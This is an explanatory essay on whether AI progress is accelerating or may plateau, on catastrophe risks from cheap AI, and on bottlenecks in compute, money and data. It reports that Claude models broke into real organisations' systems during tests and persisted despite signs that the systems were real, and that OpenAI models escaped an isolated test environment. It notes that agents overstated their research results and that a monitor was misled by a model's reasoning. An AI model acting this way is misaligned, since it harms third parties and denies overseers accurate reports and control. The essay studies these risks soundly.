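The most detailed evidence so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March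 2024 and October 2025. They were very uncertain, and would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. METR estimates that scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Different choices in the analysis give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

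The case for continued progress also depends heavily on models the public has never used. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) concedes that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump with Claude Mythos, which Anthropic restricted in April, and otherwise no change in the pace of progress. Mowshowitz thinks the unreleased models rule out that reading.

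METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more of it over the next year. These findings are the strongest evidence against an early plateau, but they are also the hardest for outsiders to check. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including its estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, on the grounds that it could help other developers.

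Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, argues that doubling overall progress implies a far larger boost to researchers. If better methods supply half the growth in effective compute, they have to improve three times as fast to double total growth, or 2.5 times as fast if they supply two-thirds. Cotra allows for a range of 2 to 3 times.

Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so output depends on the square root of labour multiplied by the square root of experiment compute. With no extra compute for experiments, speeding up progress by 2 to 3 times would take 4 to 9 times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra settles on about 10 times, close to the 12 times that Anthropic staff report informally.

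The result depends heavily on the assumption that labour and experiments matter equally. If labour had an exponent of 0.7 instead of 0.5, a 2.5-fold speed-up in methods would require less than four times the labour. The result agrees with what staff report, but this is weak support because people are poor judges of how much a tool speeds them up. Code output is no better as a guide. Anthropic found that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and said this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

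An experiment gives firmer evidence that newer models help more, though on a much narrower question. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6, which is four months older. Everyone had eight hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster. People with Fable 5 matched the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The study was a pilot and tested only one task, which had an easily measured goal.

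Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which the company meets when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, with AI as the plausible cause. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the dramatic-acceleration threshold because of what it expected from future models, not what it had observed in current ones.

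OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, a fast rise from 23% in March. Success varied widely by type of task. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing complex code for running models. Researchers chose which tasks to hand over, so these results do not show that an agent could have decided which tasks were worth doing.

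Google DeepMind, by contrast, found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress in October, even though AI wrote most of its production code, as Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, but the company credited this to more compute and investment in its organisation. By the end of November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, sounded less sceptical. In an interview published by The News International, he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains.

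Epoch has tested whether AI can invent a new training method without people (Owen and Bye 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The benchmark was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Human researchers had published it too recently for the tested models to have seen it. The agents could succeed with any method of their own that improved performance by as much.

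They spent thousands of dollars' worth of computing time on experiments, but OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved only 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 only 2%. Both also overstated their results when they wrote them up, so a company that relied on such reports could build further research on gains that did not exist. Two newer models did better but still did not fully match the human method, even though they already knew of it. The test covers one invention, so it cannot show how often AI would fail at others.

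### Where the findings agree and where they conflict

The Epoch and METR results can both be right, because a company can speed up a great deal without AI that invents training methods. Agents can write the code for an experiment, monitor it overnight and fix what breaks, so researchers can try many more of their own ideas. METR's findings are consistent with this. It reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, though researchers at Anthropic saw "signs of life". OpenAI's agents do best at monitoring, and people at Google DeepMind still guide most code changes. AI research in late 2026 therefore still depends on people, unlike the closed loop that the calculations with *r* describe.

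The disagreement between Anthropic and Google DeepMind is harder to explain. AI writes much of the code at both companies, yet METR found a marked acceleration at Anthropic, while Google DeepMind found none in its own work. Each company uses its own index, and the companies may differ in how they use AI or in how good their internal models are. METR's lower estimate of 1.4 for all developers would also fit a speed-up that is strong at Anthropic and weak elsewhere. Kavukcuoglu's later remark suggests that Google DeepMind may be starting to see the same effect, but an interview is much weaker evidence than a measured index.

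This evidence makes a plateau in the next year look unlikely, at least on tasks with clear measures of success, but it is a weaker guide to later years. As Cotra points out, faster research uses up the easy improvements sooner, so AI has to give researchers an ever larger boost just to hold the new pace. That boost could keep growing if AI learns to find new methods itself, and AI could then drive its own improvement. If AI remains an excellent assistant that depends on people for ideas, it will help them exhaust those ideas sooner, and very fast progress could end in a plateau.

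## The view that cheap AI is dangerous without superintelligence

A plateau would limit what AI can do, but not how many people use it or how much they rely on it. Some researchers therefore think AI could help cause a catastrophe while still far below superintelligence. Cheap AI might give many more people the means of mass killing. It might replace so many workers, officials and soldiers that most people lose their influence over those in power. Companies and governments might also install it everywhere while it still makes serious mistakes. These dangers require different levels of AI ability, and lower prices do not make all of them worse.

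### Many hands

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

Bostrom thinks the world was lucky that nuclear weapons are hard to make. A bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. In his "easy nukes" thought experiment, anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Secrecy would fail because Leo Szilard, who conceived the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, could hardly have persuaded colleagues to stop publishing without telling them why. Governments could not confiscate all glass,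 metal and batteries either. Bostrom expects that extortionists, nihilists and people curious to see what would happen would destroy many cities. In his optimistic version, governments keep some order through constant surveillance and on-the-spot executions.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from breaking the law, and there is no dependable way to solve global problems when vital national interests are at stake. People's motives also vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly themselves. Devastation means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more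 than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade. Bostrom thinks nobody can reasonably be confident that the hypothesis is false, though he does not claim that it is true.

A more destructive weapon can threaten civilisation even if it is harder to make. If a five-person team needed a year to build one small nuclear device, most cities would probably survive. But Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably fall within a few years if the same team could release a pathogen that kills billions, since only one group would have to succeed. He cites al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo as groups that sought such weapons and would probably have used them.

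AI could pose this danger without being superintelligent. It would only have to help an ordinary buyer through steps that used to take rare expertise. The risk therefore depends heavily on whether AI levels off before it can give that help. If it does, the plateau protects everyone for as long as it lasts. Otherwise, the dangerous ability remains and gets cheaper every year.

A short calculation shows how the risk of catastrophe grows with the number of people or groups that hold a dangerous capability. Suppose there are *n* of them, and each has a probability *p* of using the capability to cause a catastrophe in a given year. If they act independently, the chance that none of them does so is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The table sets *p* at one in a million. Nobody has measured this probability, so the results are only illustrative.

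| Holders | Chance of a catastrophe in a year | Chance over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | Over 99.99% |

Defences would have to improve in proportion to the number of holders. For a million holders to pose no more risk than ten, *p* would have to fall by a factor of 100,000, to one in 100 billion.

A one-in-a-million annual chance of causing a catastrophe is clearly too high for people who merely use today's AI. Nearly a billion people use ChatGPT, according to computer scientist Boaz Barak's July 2026 essay *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* At that rate, they would cause close to a thousand catastrophes a year, and they have caused none. To count as a holder in the formula, a person needs an AI that really helps with mass killing, a way past its safeguards, and the materials and skill to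 act on its advice. Some people do have the intent. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) includes biological misuse among the malicious activity the company disrupted.

The assumption that holders act independently is also wrong. Bostrom expects one attack to make others more likely, because it would show everyone what is possible. A war or a new extremist movement could also push many holders towards violence in the same year. Suppose *p* is zero in nine years out of ten and one in 100,000 in the tenth. The average is still one in a million, but with a million holders the chance of a catastrophe in a given year drops from 63% to 10%. The bad year would have about ten catastrophes. Clustering therefore makes catastrophic years rarer but much worse, since a society that could recover from one catastrophe might not recover from ten.

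*p* would also not stay the same as the number of holders grew. Suppose a thousand people would each have a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of causing a catastrophe if they had the capability, and everyone else would have none. If those thousand get it first, the yearly risk is immediately about 63%, and another 999,000 holders add nothing. If they get it last, there is no risk until they can afford it. The risk during a plateau may therefore rise most when the most determined groups can first afford the capability, long before a million people have it.

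A small number of holders can be dangerous too. Bostrom describes a "safe first strike" world, in which only a few powerful states can cause devastation but each has a strong incentive to attack before its rival does. If ten states each had a 1% chance per year of causing devastation, the combined yearly risk would be 9.6%, about the same as for 100,000 holders with a one-in-a-million chance each. If falling costs spread a capability that would otherwise have started a race between states to strike first, they could lower the risk from states while raising it from everyone else.

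Defences could also reduce *p* over time. Bostrom accepts that a vulnerability can close once protection becomes affordable. Barak notes that attackers who want biological, chemical or nuclear weapons need materials, manufacturing and a means of distribution as well as information. He also thinks detection deters people more than refusal does. A North Korean intelligence officer might try a model that could only refuse to help, but would hesitate if the attempt could expose the whole plan. This deterrent works only if someone monitors how the model is used, and the developer cannot monitor an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computer.

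Bostrom sees limited promise in halting technology or changing human motives. He concludes that a general defence would require far stronger policing and global governance, including real-time worldwide surveillance. The economist Robin Hanson replies in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that anyone who looks for new benefits of stronger governance should look equally hard for new harms. The objection is serious because a government able to watch everyone could itself cause a catastrophe. Bostrom also suggests narrower measures that avoid most of this danger. For example, a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so nobody else needs to buy a synthesis machine.

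### When the powerful no longer need people

Governments that rely on taxes have always needed citizens who work, armies have needed soldiers who obey, and companies have needed staff. Because these people can strike, desert or emigrate, they have some influence even where they can't vote. The gradual disempowerment argument is that AI could take this influence away without trying to seize power. It would only have to outcompete people in almost every role, from work and decision-making to art and companionship.

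The process would happen in the economy, the state and culture at the same time. Companies would replace staff with AI because their competitors were doing so. As wages shrank, governments would draw more of their revenue from AI companies and owners of capital, and would have less reason to care what everyone else wanted. AI would also produce more of what people read and watch, including the arguments about how much to hand over to AI. In the past, a culture that left its people unable to work tended to die out, but such a culture could prosper once AI did the work. Each of these changes would make the others harder to reverse, since people without income have less political influence, and a state that does not need them has less reason to protect their income.

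For this to happen, AI would have to do most jobs about as well as an average worker, with robots for the physical ones. That is roughly AGI, which the systems of late 2026 have not reached. A plateau at a lower level would leave many jobs to people, but AI would keep replacing workers for a while as prices fell, because cost often decides who does a job. If an AI can do a job properly but costs ten times as much as the person, it becomes cheaper than the person in about 20 months if its price falls fourfold each year.

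Tom Davidson of Forethought doubts that everyone would lose power this way. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he points out that when wages disappear, income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. They could have AI invest for them, and governments could tax anything that AI systems earned for themselves. Owners would also be the main paying audience for culture. The few dozen people who run the leading governments and AI companies would have strong reasons to keep control and would be few enough to reach an agreement. Davidson therefore expects power to end up with a small group of people, unless the AI is misaligned. He guesses that all humans losing power to well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either of the outcomes he fears more, extreme concentration of power and a catastrophe from misalignment.

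Defenders of the argument reply that legal ownership may not bring control. British tax officials still collect revenue in the king's name, but the king has little say in how the government spends it. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because English kings lost much of their power through civil war and revolution, not gradually and unnoticed. The defenders' stronger point is that property depends on a state willing to enforce it. People who lose their savings today can go back to work, but they could not if AI had taken the jobs.

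A plateau would weaken some of Davidson's other replies. He expects millions of superintelligent systems to work on alignment during the process, and truthful superintelligent assistants to warn leaders who are heading for disaster. Neither would exist in a plateau, though expert-level assistants could still give warnings. But a plateau would strengthen his argument that people can respond to a gradual problem as it appears, because they would have more time. Even if he is right that some people would stay in charge, most of the population would still lose its leverage.

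### Coups with fewer people

A small group might also take power deliberately. Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove one of the main obstacles to seizing a state, the need for many people to cooperate. In Moscow in August 1991, soldiers would not storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. AI could do the work of such soldiers, and of the officials who support them, without refusing.

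They describe several ways this could happen. A head of state could fill the army and the civil service with AI loyal to one person. Someone at a developer could build a secret loyalty into models that other institutions then adopt. Or a small group could keep the best AI to itself and use it for planning, hacking and weapons development. Barak describes a "Country of IRS agents in a datacenter", AI tax officials who would not leak, resign or blow the whistle if a government told them to go after its opponents.

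Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe AI that surpasses top human experts in the fields that matter for seizing power. Such AI would be more capable than gradual disempowerment requires, but it would not have to be superintelligent. Officials could use much less capable AI for repression. An AI that goes through tax files or private messages as competently as a clerk could do a lot of harm if a government ran a million copies. To replace soldiers, a government would also need drones and robots that work reliably in the field.

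Falling costs would make some of these plans harder, because a group cannot keep the best AI to itself if its rivals can soon afford something just as good. Rivals also catch up more easily when the best AI stops improving. But a president who already commands the army needs only AI that obeys, even if others have AI just as good, and lower prices make a large workforce of such AI affordable.

Barak thinks training AI to refuse illegal orders will fail as a main defence, because a model inside a classified system has too little information about the outside world to recognise a power grab, and armed forces will press for models that refuse less. He would rather give strong AI to the press, the public and the bodies that oversee the government. He observes that legislatures and courts have adapted to AI much more slowly than the executive, so a plateau would help them if they used the extra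 years to catch up.

Barak's advice conflicts with one of the main defences against the danger of AI in many hands, which is to restrict strong AI to trusted users. This keeps it away from terrorists, but it also leaves fewer people able to check what governments and large companies do with it. If AI plateaued and its costs kept falling, access would gradually widen, whether or not that was safer than restricting it.

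### Flawed systems used everywhere

Mediocre AI can also do great harm. A company may install a system that makes more mistakes than its staff if the system is much cheaper and others bear the consequences of its mistakes. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, adds that AI could cause larger accidents even where it makes fewer mistakes, because one fault could disable a whole network.

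Suppose a thousand hospitals each rely on a human scheduler who makes a serious error on one day in a hundred. On an average day about ten hospitals have a problem, and the others can help them. Then all thousand switch to the same AI, which fails on only one day in 200 but fails everywhere at once. This halves the average number of failures, but about twice a year every hospital has a problem on the same day.

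This danger requires the least ability, because the AI only has to convince its buyers. In one extreme fictional scenario, a company replaces its architects with a chatbot that designs attractive but badly planned buildings. The developer still makes money because the designs were so cheap, and the tenants are left with the flaws. Other industries follow, and investors dismiss experts' objections as attempts to protect their jobs. Eventually, the US government connects an AI warning system to its nuclear weapons after the system does well in over a million hours of simulations. A few months later, the system mistakes a group of balloons for missiles and starts a nuclear war.

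The scenario's author considers it very unlikely, partly because the public already distrusts technology companies and would demand regulation long before the scenario reached its end. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that organisations extend trust gradually, so a badly designed block of flats would make people wary of automating something more important. A plateau would also give people years to learn where the same systems fail. But experts are best placed to spot those failures, and lower prices give companies a reason to dismiss them before they can.

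Several incidents in 2026 showed that AI can be reckless without being superintelligent. Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had put the models online. Anthropic found that the models tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real and kept pursuing the task even when this could do harm. One model stopped after concluding that its target was real, but it usually carried on when researchers reran the test from various points.

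OpenAI had this problem too. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) notes that OpenAI had disclosed nine days earlier that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. In August the UK AI Security Institute reported unauthorised actions by a Claude model on the live internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the testers had deliberately given the model internet access, so the configuration error does not explain that case.

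The conditions were unusual, because the models had orders to attack something and ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its public products. The company searched about 481 million records of its models' activity and found no other case as severe as the four. It also found no sign that the models had coordinated, hidden what they did or pursued any goal beyond the exercise. The harm was nowhere near a catastrophe, but the incidents count against the idea that AI is dangerous only if it seeks power, since ordinary persistence at a task was enough to get these models into real systems.

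The four incidents also complicate one of Barak's reasons for optimism. He thinks current models show "bounded misalignment", in which they may go about a task in the wrong way but do not secretly pursue another goal. One AI can then monitor another with little risk that the two will conspire. The incidents fit his description of how models fail, but they also show that monitoring can fail without conspiracy. Anthropic found that one type of monitor would have missed the worst incident because the model's written reasoning persuaded the monitor that nothing real was at stake.

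Developers can reduce such recklessness without building more capable AI. In a simulated version of the worst incident, the model responsible took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about this result because the newer models took the harmful action only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. In a plateau, developers could keep working to lower the 30% rate. But the older models would not improve by themselves, and anyone who had downloaded a similar open-weight model could keep running it.

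### Harms that make one another worse

A catastrophe could come from several harms combined rather than from a single attack or accident. In the polycrisis model that Bales sets out, AI causes several distinct harms, these make one another much worse, and the combined harm causes or amounts to an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential. Bales assumes a world in which no single actor dominates, people can keep up with the pace of change if they use AI tools, and no AI pursues a goal without limit. A plateau would probably look much like this, although Bales also assumes that AI keeps improving rapidly.

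The harms interact mainly by weakening society's ability to respond. Unemployment and inequality can cause unrest, which makes governments less effective. Repeated attacks can exhaust the people who deal with them, much as Covid at its peak left British hospitals with little spare capacity. Rich people who can pay for private hospitals and gated homes have less reason to fix public problems, and disinformation makes it harder for people to agree on what the problems are. A society weakened this way would be worse at stopping the attackers in the many-hands calculation, so *p* would rise along with *n*.

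Bales thinks this could lead to an extreme concentration of power, or to a society run by AI systems that compete for narrow interests and pursue crude targets such as GDP. It could also make an AI takeover easier. The case for a safe plateau relies on people resisting a takeover, but a divided society that had already put AI in charge of its institutions might resist much less, so a less capable AI could succeed.

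Bales argues only that this is plausible enough to deserve study, and deliberately sets aside effects that could reduce the risk. A dramatic accident might lead to careful regulation. AI might help people who defend computer systems more than those who attack them, or make governments better at their work. Without an estimate of these effects, the model shows how a catastrophe could build up but not how likely one is.

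Barak believes that things will more likely than not go well. If the arrival of AGI does end badly, he guesses that the cause will be a combination of problems, which he calls a "hot mess". He compares it to the First World War, which none of the participants intended to become a four-year global conflict. In his example, people blame AI for job losses, and data centre construction slows. Computing power runs short, so companies serve their most lucrative clients first. A terrorist group then uses AI in a serious but not catastrophic attack, and the US government restricts all new models to laboratories and national security. China begins its own secret programme. Eventually one side believes it has a large but temporary advantage and strikes first.

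Only part of this story fits a plateau with falling costs. A shortage of computing would push prices up, and the race at the end depends on each government believing that much stronger AI is within reach. If both could see that progress had stalled, they would have less reason to strike. But outsiders would find it hard to confirm a stall inside secret programmes, so a government could go to war over a breakthrough its rival had not made.

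## Whether the inputs that drive progress will run out

A stall in AI would probably begin with a shortage of compute, data or money. Developers have improved AI largely by multiplying these inputs every year, and no physical input can multiply forever. People disagree about when growth in these inputs will slow, and about whether slower growth would stop the most advanced AI from improving or only make it improve more slowly.

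### Why each gain costs more

The usual scaling law for language models is

L = A·C^(−α) + L₀

L is a model's average error when it predicts the next piece of text, and C is its training compute. L₀ is the error that would remain with unlimited compute, because nobody can predict exactly what a writer will put next. The other term, A·C^(−α), is the avoidable error, where A is a constant and α determines how quickly this error shrinks as compute grows.

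In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind measured how error falls as models and datasets grow. Their results imply an α of about 0.155 if a developer splits compute optimally between the two. Multiplying compute by *k* then multiplies the avoidable error by *k*^(−0.155), so halving it takes 2^(1/0.155), or roughly 90, times as much compute. A developer who spent $1 billion on a training run would have to spend almost $90 billion on the next to halve the avoidable error, and nearly $8 trillion to halve it again.

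Those calculations assume that chips and methods stay the same, but both have improved quickly. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, the avoidable error falls by 30% a year and halves in just under two years. Capability indices rise by a fixed number of points each time effective compute multiplies by a given factor, so they rise linearly over time when compute grows exponentially.

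A small fall in error can also make a large practical difference. If an AI cannot recover from mistakes, halving its error rate per step lets it complete tasks with twice as many steps with the same chance of success. However, errors in predicting text are not the same as errors in a task, and the formula does not cover the reasoning training behind much of the recent progress.

A steady trend therefore doesn't show whether a plateau is coming. METR does not fit an S-shaped curve to its time horizons because the early part of such a curve looks exponential, and tiny differences in the data would greatly change the estimated ceiling. Predicting a plateau requires looking at the inputs that drive progress.

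### Seven possible bottlenecks

Genewein and colleagues list seven things that could hold AI back between AGI and superintelligence, and what might counter each. They leave open which would only slow progress and which could stop it for years.

| Bottleneck | How it could slow progress | What might counter it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Good training data grows too slowly | Simulations, practice with feedback, methods that need less data |
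| Money and resources | Investment, chips, energy or building sites fall short | Income from AI, greater efficiency, more construction |
| Present methods | Large neural networks may not be enough for AGI | New methods, perhaps found with AI's help |
| Harder research | Researchers have already made the easy improvements | AI that picks better experiments and costs less to run |
| Abstraction | Models trained on human concepts may not form new ones | Large groups of AI systems, learning through interaction |
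| Evaluation | People may be unable to score work better than their own | AI that writes tests and assists human judges |
| Deliberate slowdown | Accidents, misuse or public anger lead to limits | Commercial pressure and rivalry between countries |

Some of these counters are much weaker than others. More construction can relieve a chip shortage within a few years, but Genewein and colleagues concede that nobody yet knows how to evaluate general ability above the human level while keeping the systems safe.

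### Money

Five technology companies could spend as much as $828 billion on infrastructure in 2026, according to *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Until recently, the big cloud companies paid for such spending out of profits. *The AI crash is what the revolution needs* (Croucher, 2026) cites a European Central Bank review which found that free cash flow turned negative this year for most of the big American cloud companies. They increasingly borrow to cover the shortfall, and some of the debt is off their balance sheets.

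In November, investors lost some confidence. On the 5th, the S&P 500 fell 4.4% and the Nasdaq entered a correction after midterm voters backed limits on data centres, as Stanciuc reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) reports that the cost of insuring the debt of CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, reached a record. Two weeks later, the Nasdaq fell 10% in its worst week since 2020.

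The fall in share prices is weak evidence that AI has run out of money. Rising interest rates and a scandal around Nvidia's chief executive caused part of the fall. Nvidia's quarterly revenue had more than doubled in a year, to $115.8 billion, and the central bank found that the cloud companies' earnings had broadly kept pace with expectations. Debt matters more than share prices, because a company can keep building after its shares fall but has to stop when its cash runs out if it cannot borrow. Croucher compares the boom to telecoms in the late 1990s, when many builders went bankrupt but demand eventually caught up with the networks they had built.

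Even without a crash, the forecasts imply much slower growth in spending. The central bank's review cites estimates that the biggest American technology companies could spend a cumulative $5.5 trillion by 2030. If that total covers 2026 to 2030, and spending in 2026 is about $828 billion, spending would grow by only about 14% a year. If the total starts in 2027, the figure is about 21%. The cloud companies' capital spending has recently grown by about 70% a year. Even the forecast spending, which already worries lenders, would therefore not sustain the growth that produced the recent trend.

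### Chips and the room left to grow

The leading AI companies have partly escaped this limit by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025. The five developers with the most compute probably used less than half. The rest went to other companies' models and to uses such as choosing which posts and ads people see.

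That leaves room to grow, but perhaps not for long. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* for autumn 2026 estimated that compute spending grows fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year. Chips also provide about 30% more computing power per dollar each year. If the two companies started with 20% of the world's compute and both grew at OpenAI's rate, they would need all of it by the second half of 2029, or by early 2028 at Anthropic's rate. They cannot have all of it, so either their growth slows before then or the whole industry grows faster.

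Epoch AI calculates that once the leading companies can grow no faster than the industry, the world would have to more than double its capital spending on AI every year to keep up fourfold growth. Spending would start from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, and increasing it that quickly would be feasible only if AI had begun to accelerate economic growth dramatically. The price of renting AI chips rose 30% during early 2026, which suggests that supply was already tight.

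Building also takes longer at larger scales. In a 2025 analysis, Epoch AI estimated that a company can rent $30 million worth of chips almost at once but needs about half a year to buy a billion dollars' worth. A $3 billion data centre takes one to two years. At $300 billion the industry would need new chip factories, which take four to five years. Overall, each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year. Investors want to see what one generation of data centres earns before they pay for a much larger one, so longer lead times slow growth. At the time of the analysis, OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute and was increasing it 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but after adjusting for lead times Epoch put the date at about 2035.

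This slowdown has not shown up yet. OpenAI's spending has since grown faster than 2.2-fold a year, and xAI had already shown that a data centre can be built faster than usual by finishing its first Colossus site in 122 days. But Anthropic and OpenAI mostly rent their compute, so they have been able to grow by taking capacity that might have gone to other customers. The harder test of Epoch's estimate will come when they need factories and power stations that nobody has started to build.

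### Power and public opposition

OpenAI's data centres could draw 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later, roughly the output of two large nuclear reactors. The company expects to pass 10 gigawatts in 2027. Large American power plants have taken two to six years to build.

The world as a whole has enough electricity for AI to keep growing. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, projected that AI data centres would use about 1.2% of global electricity by the end of the decade, and it found no compelling reason for growth to stop before then. Developers can split a training run between several sites to reduce demand on any one grid. The difficulty is getting enough power to a particular place on time, with the consent of the people who live there. Research that Croucher cites found that data centres raise electricity prices more for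 households than for businesses, though they raise them for both.

This opposition is the closest thing so far to a deliberate slowdown. Analysts at UBS estimate that pauses in construction could put at risk around 30% of the data centre capacity that America expects to add in 2028, Reuters reports. But while additions grow 2.5-fold a year, losing 30% of one year's total would delay growth by only about five months. To cause a plateau, the pauses would have to last for years and spread to other countries.

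### Data and harder research

Datasets for training general models have recently grown 2.7-fold a year, much faster than people write useful text. Researchers have estimated that developers could use up the supply of suitable human text within this decade. Models can generate more text, but a model trained repeatedly on its own unfiltered output stops improving and can get worse.

A model's own outputs can be useful training data if they are filtered. Developers can have a model spend extra compute on a problem, keep only its best answers and train the next model on them, much as AlphaZero improved by training on games against itself. This turns compute into data and works very well in mathematics. Genewein and colleagues therefore think a shortage of data may slow progress without stopping it, provided developers can expand simulation and practice as fast as they expand compute.

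However, the method needs a reliable way to grade answers, and most fields have nothing like a proof checker. In those fields, the shortage of data becomes a shortage of reliable grades, which buying more chips does not fix. AI could then keep improving at mathematics and coding while its judgment levelled off.

Research also gets harder as a field matures. Chip research, for example, needed 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971. In AI, much of the extra effort goes into larger experiments, because a method that helps a small model may fail in a big one. Also, the more chips a run uses, the more time they spend moving data between one another instead of calculating. AI assistants can help researchers choose better experiments, but those experiments still need compute. So a shortage of compute would slow the search for better methods as well as the training of new models.

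### A model of a compute slowdown

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, turn this last point into a forecast. In their model, an AI's time horizon depends on its effective training compute. Better methods come from experiments, whose only input is compute. New ideas may get harder to find as methods improve, so experiments need ever more compute to keep methods improving at a steady rate.

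OpenAI's compute and METR's time horizons had both grown exponentially at steady rates for years. Within the model, that is possible only if the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute, so if compute growth halves, time horizon growth halves too. A horizon that used to double every seven months would then double every 14 months. Starting from two hours, an AI would take more than seven years to reach a working month of 167 hours, instead of less than four.

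Whitfill and colleagues tested part of this on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose developers used the same methods at several sizes. Time horizon rose with training compute roughly as the model predicts over about four orders of magnitude, though it levelled off somewhat at the top. They do not regard two families as decisive evidence.

They then used OpenAI's spending projections, under which compute growth slows from about 2028. On those projections, AI that can complete month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. AI that can complete them 80% of the time arrives seven years later than the simple trend suggests. The delay is longer at 80% because the tasks AI can do that reliably are shorter, so more of the remaining growth falls in the slow years.

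The model leaves out research labour, both human and artificial. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this omission excludes a takeoff driven by software alone, in which AI researchers keep finding better methods on a fixed stock of chips. The forecast is therefore not evidence against one. Adding labour does not change the result if labour and compute grow at similar rates, but AI labour may now be growing far faster than compute. Epoch AI found in October that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at list prices, had recently been doubling about every month.

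### How the forecast has fared

The slowdown is still in the future, but the model's account of normal times can already be checked. GPT-5 had a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025. If time horizons had doubled every seven months, the best models of November 2026 would have reached about 10 hours. They reached about a working week, and Faisal puts the current doubling time at roughly 3.6 months.

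That is tenfold growth a year, up from about 3.3-fold. If the horizon's growth were proportional to compute's, growth in OpenAI's compute would also have had to speed up to about tenfold a year, but it has been about fourfold. Something other than compute must have contributed much more than the model allows.

The forecast dates now look too late. A working month is only about two doublings beyond a working week. Even at the old pace of seven months per doubling, models would reach a working month at 50% reliability in early 2028, before the projected slowdown has had much effect. If each doubling took 14 months from now on, they would reach it in spring 2029, about four years ahead of the forecast.

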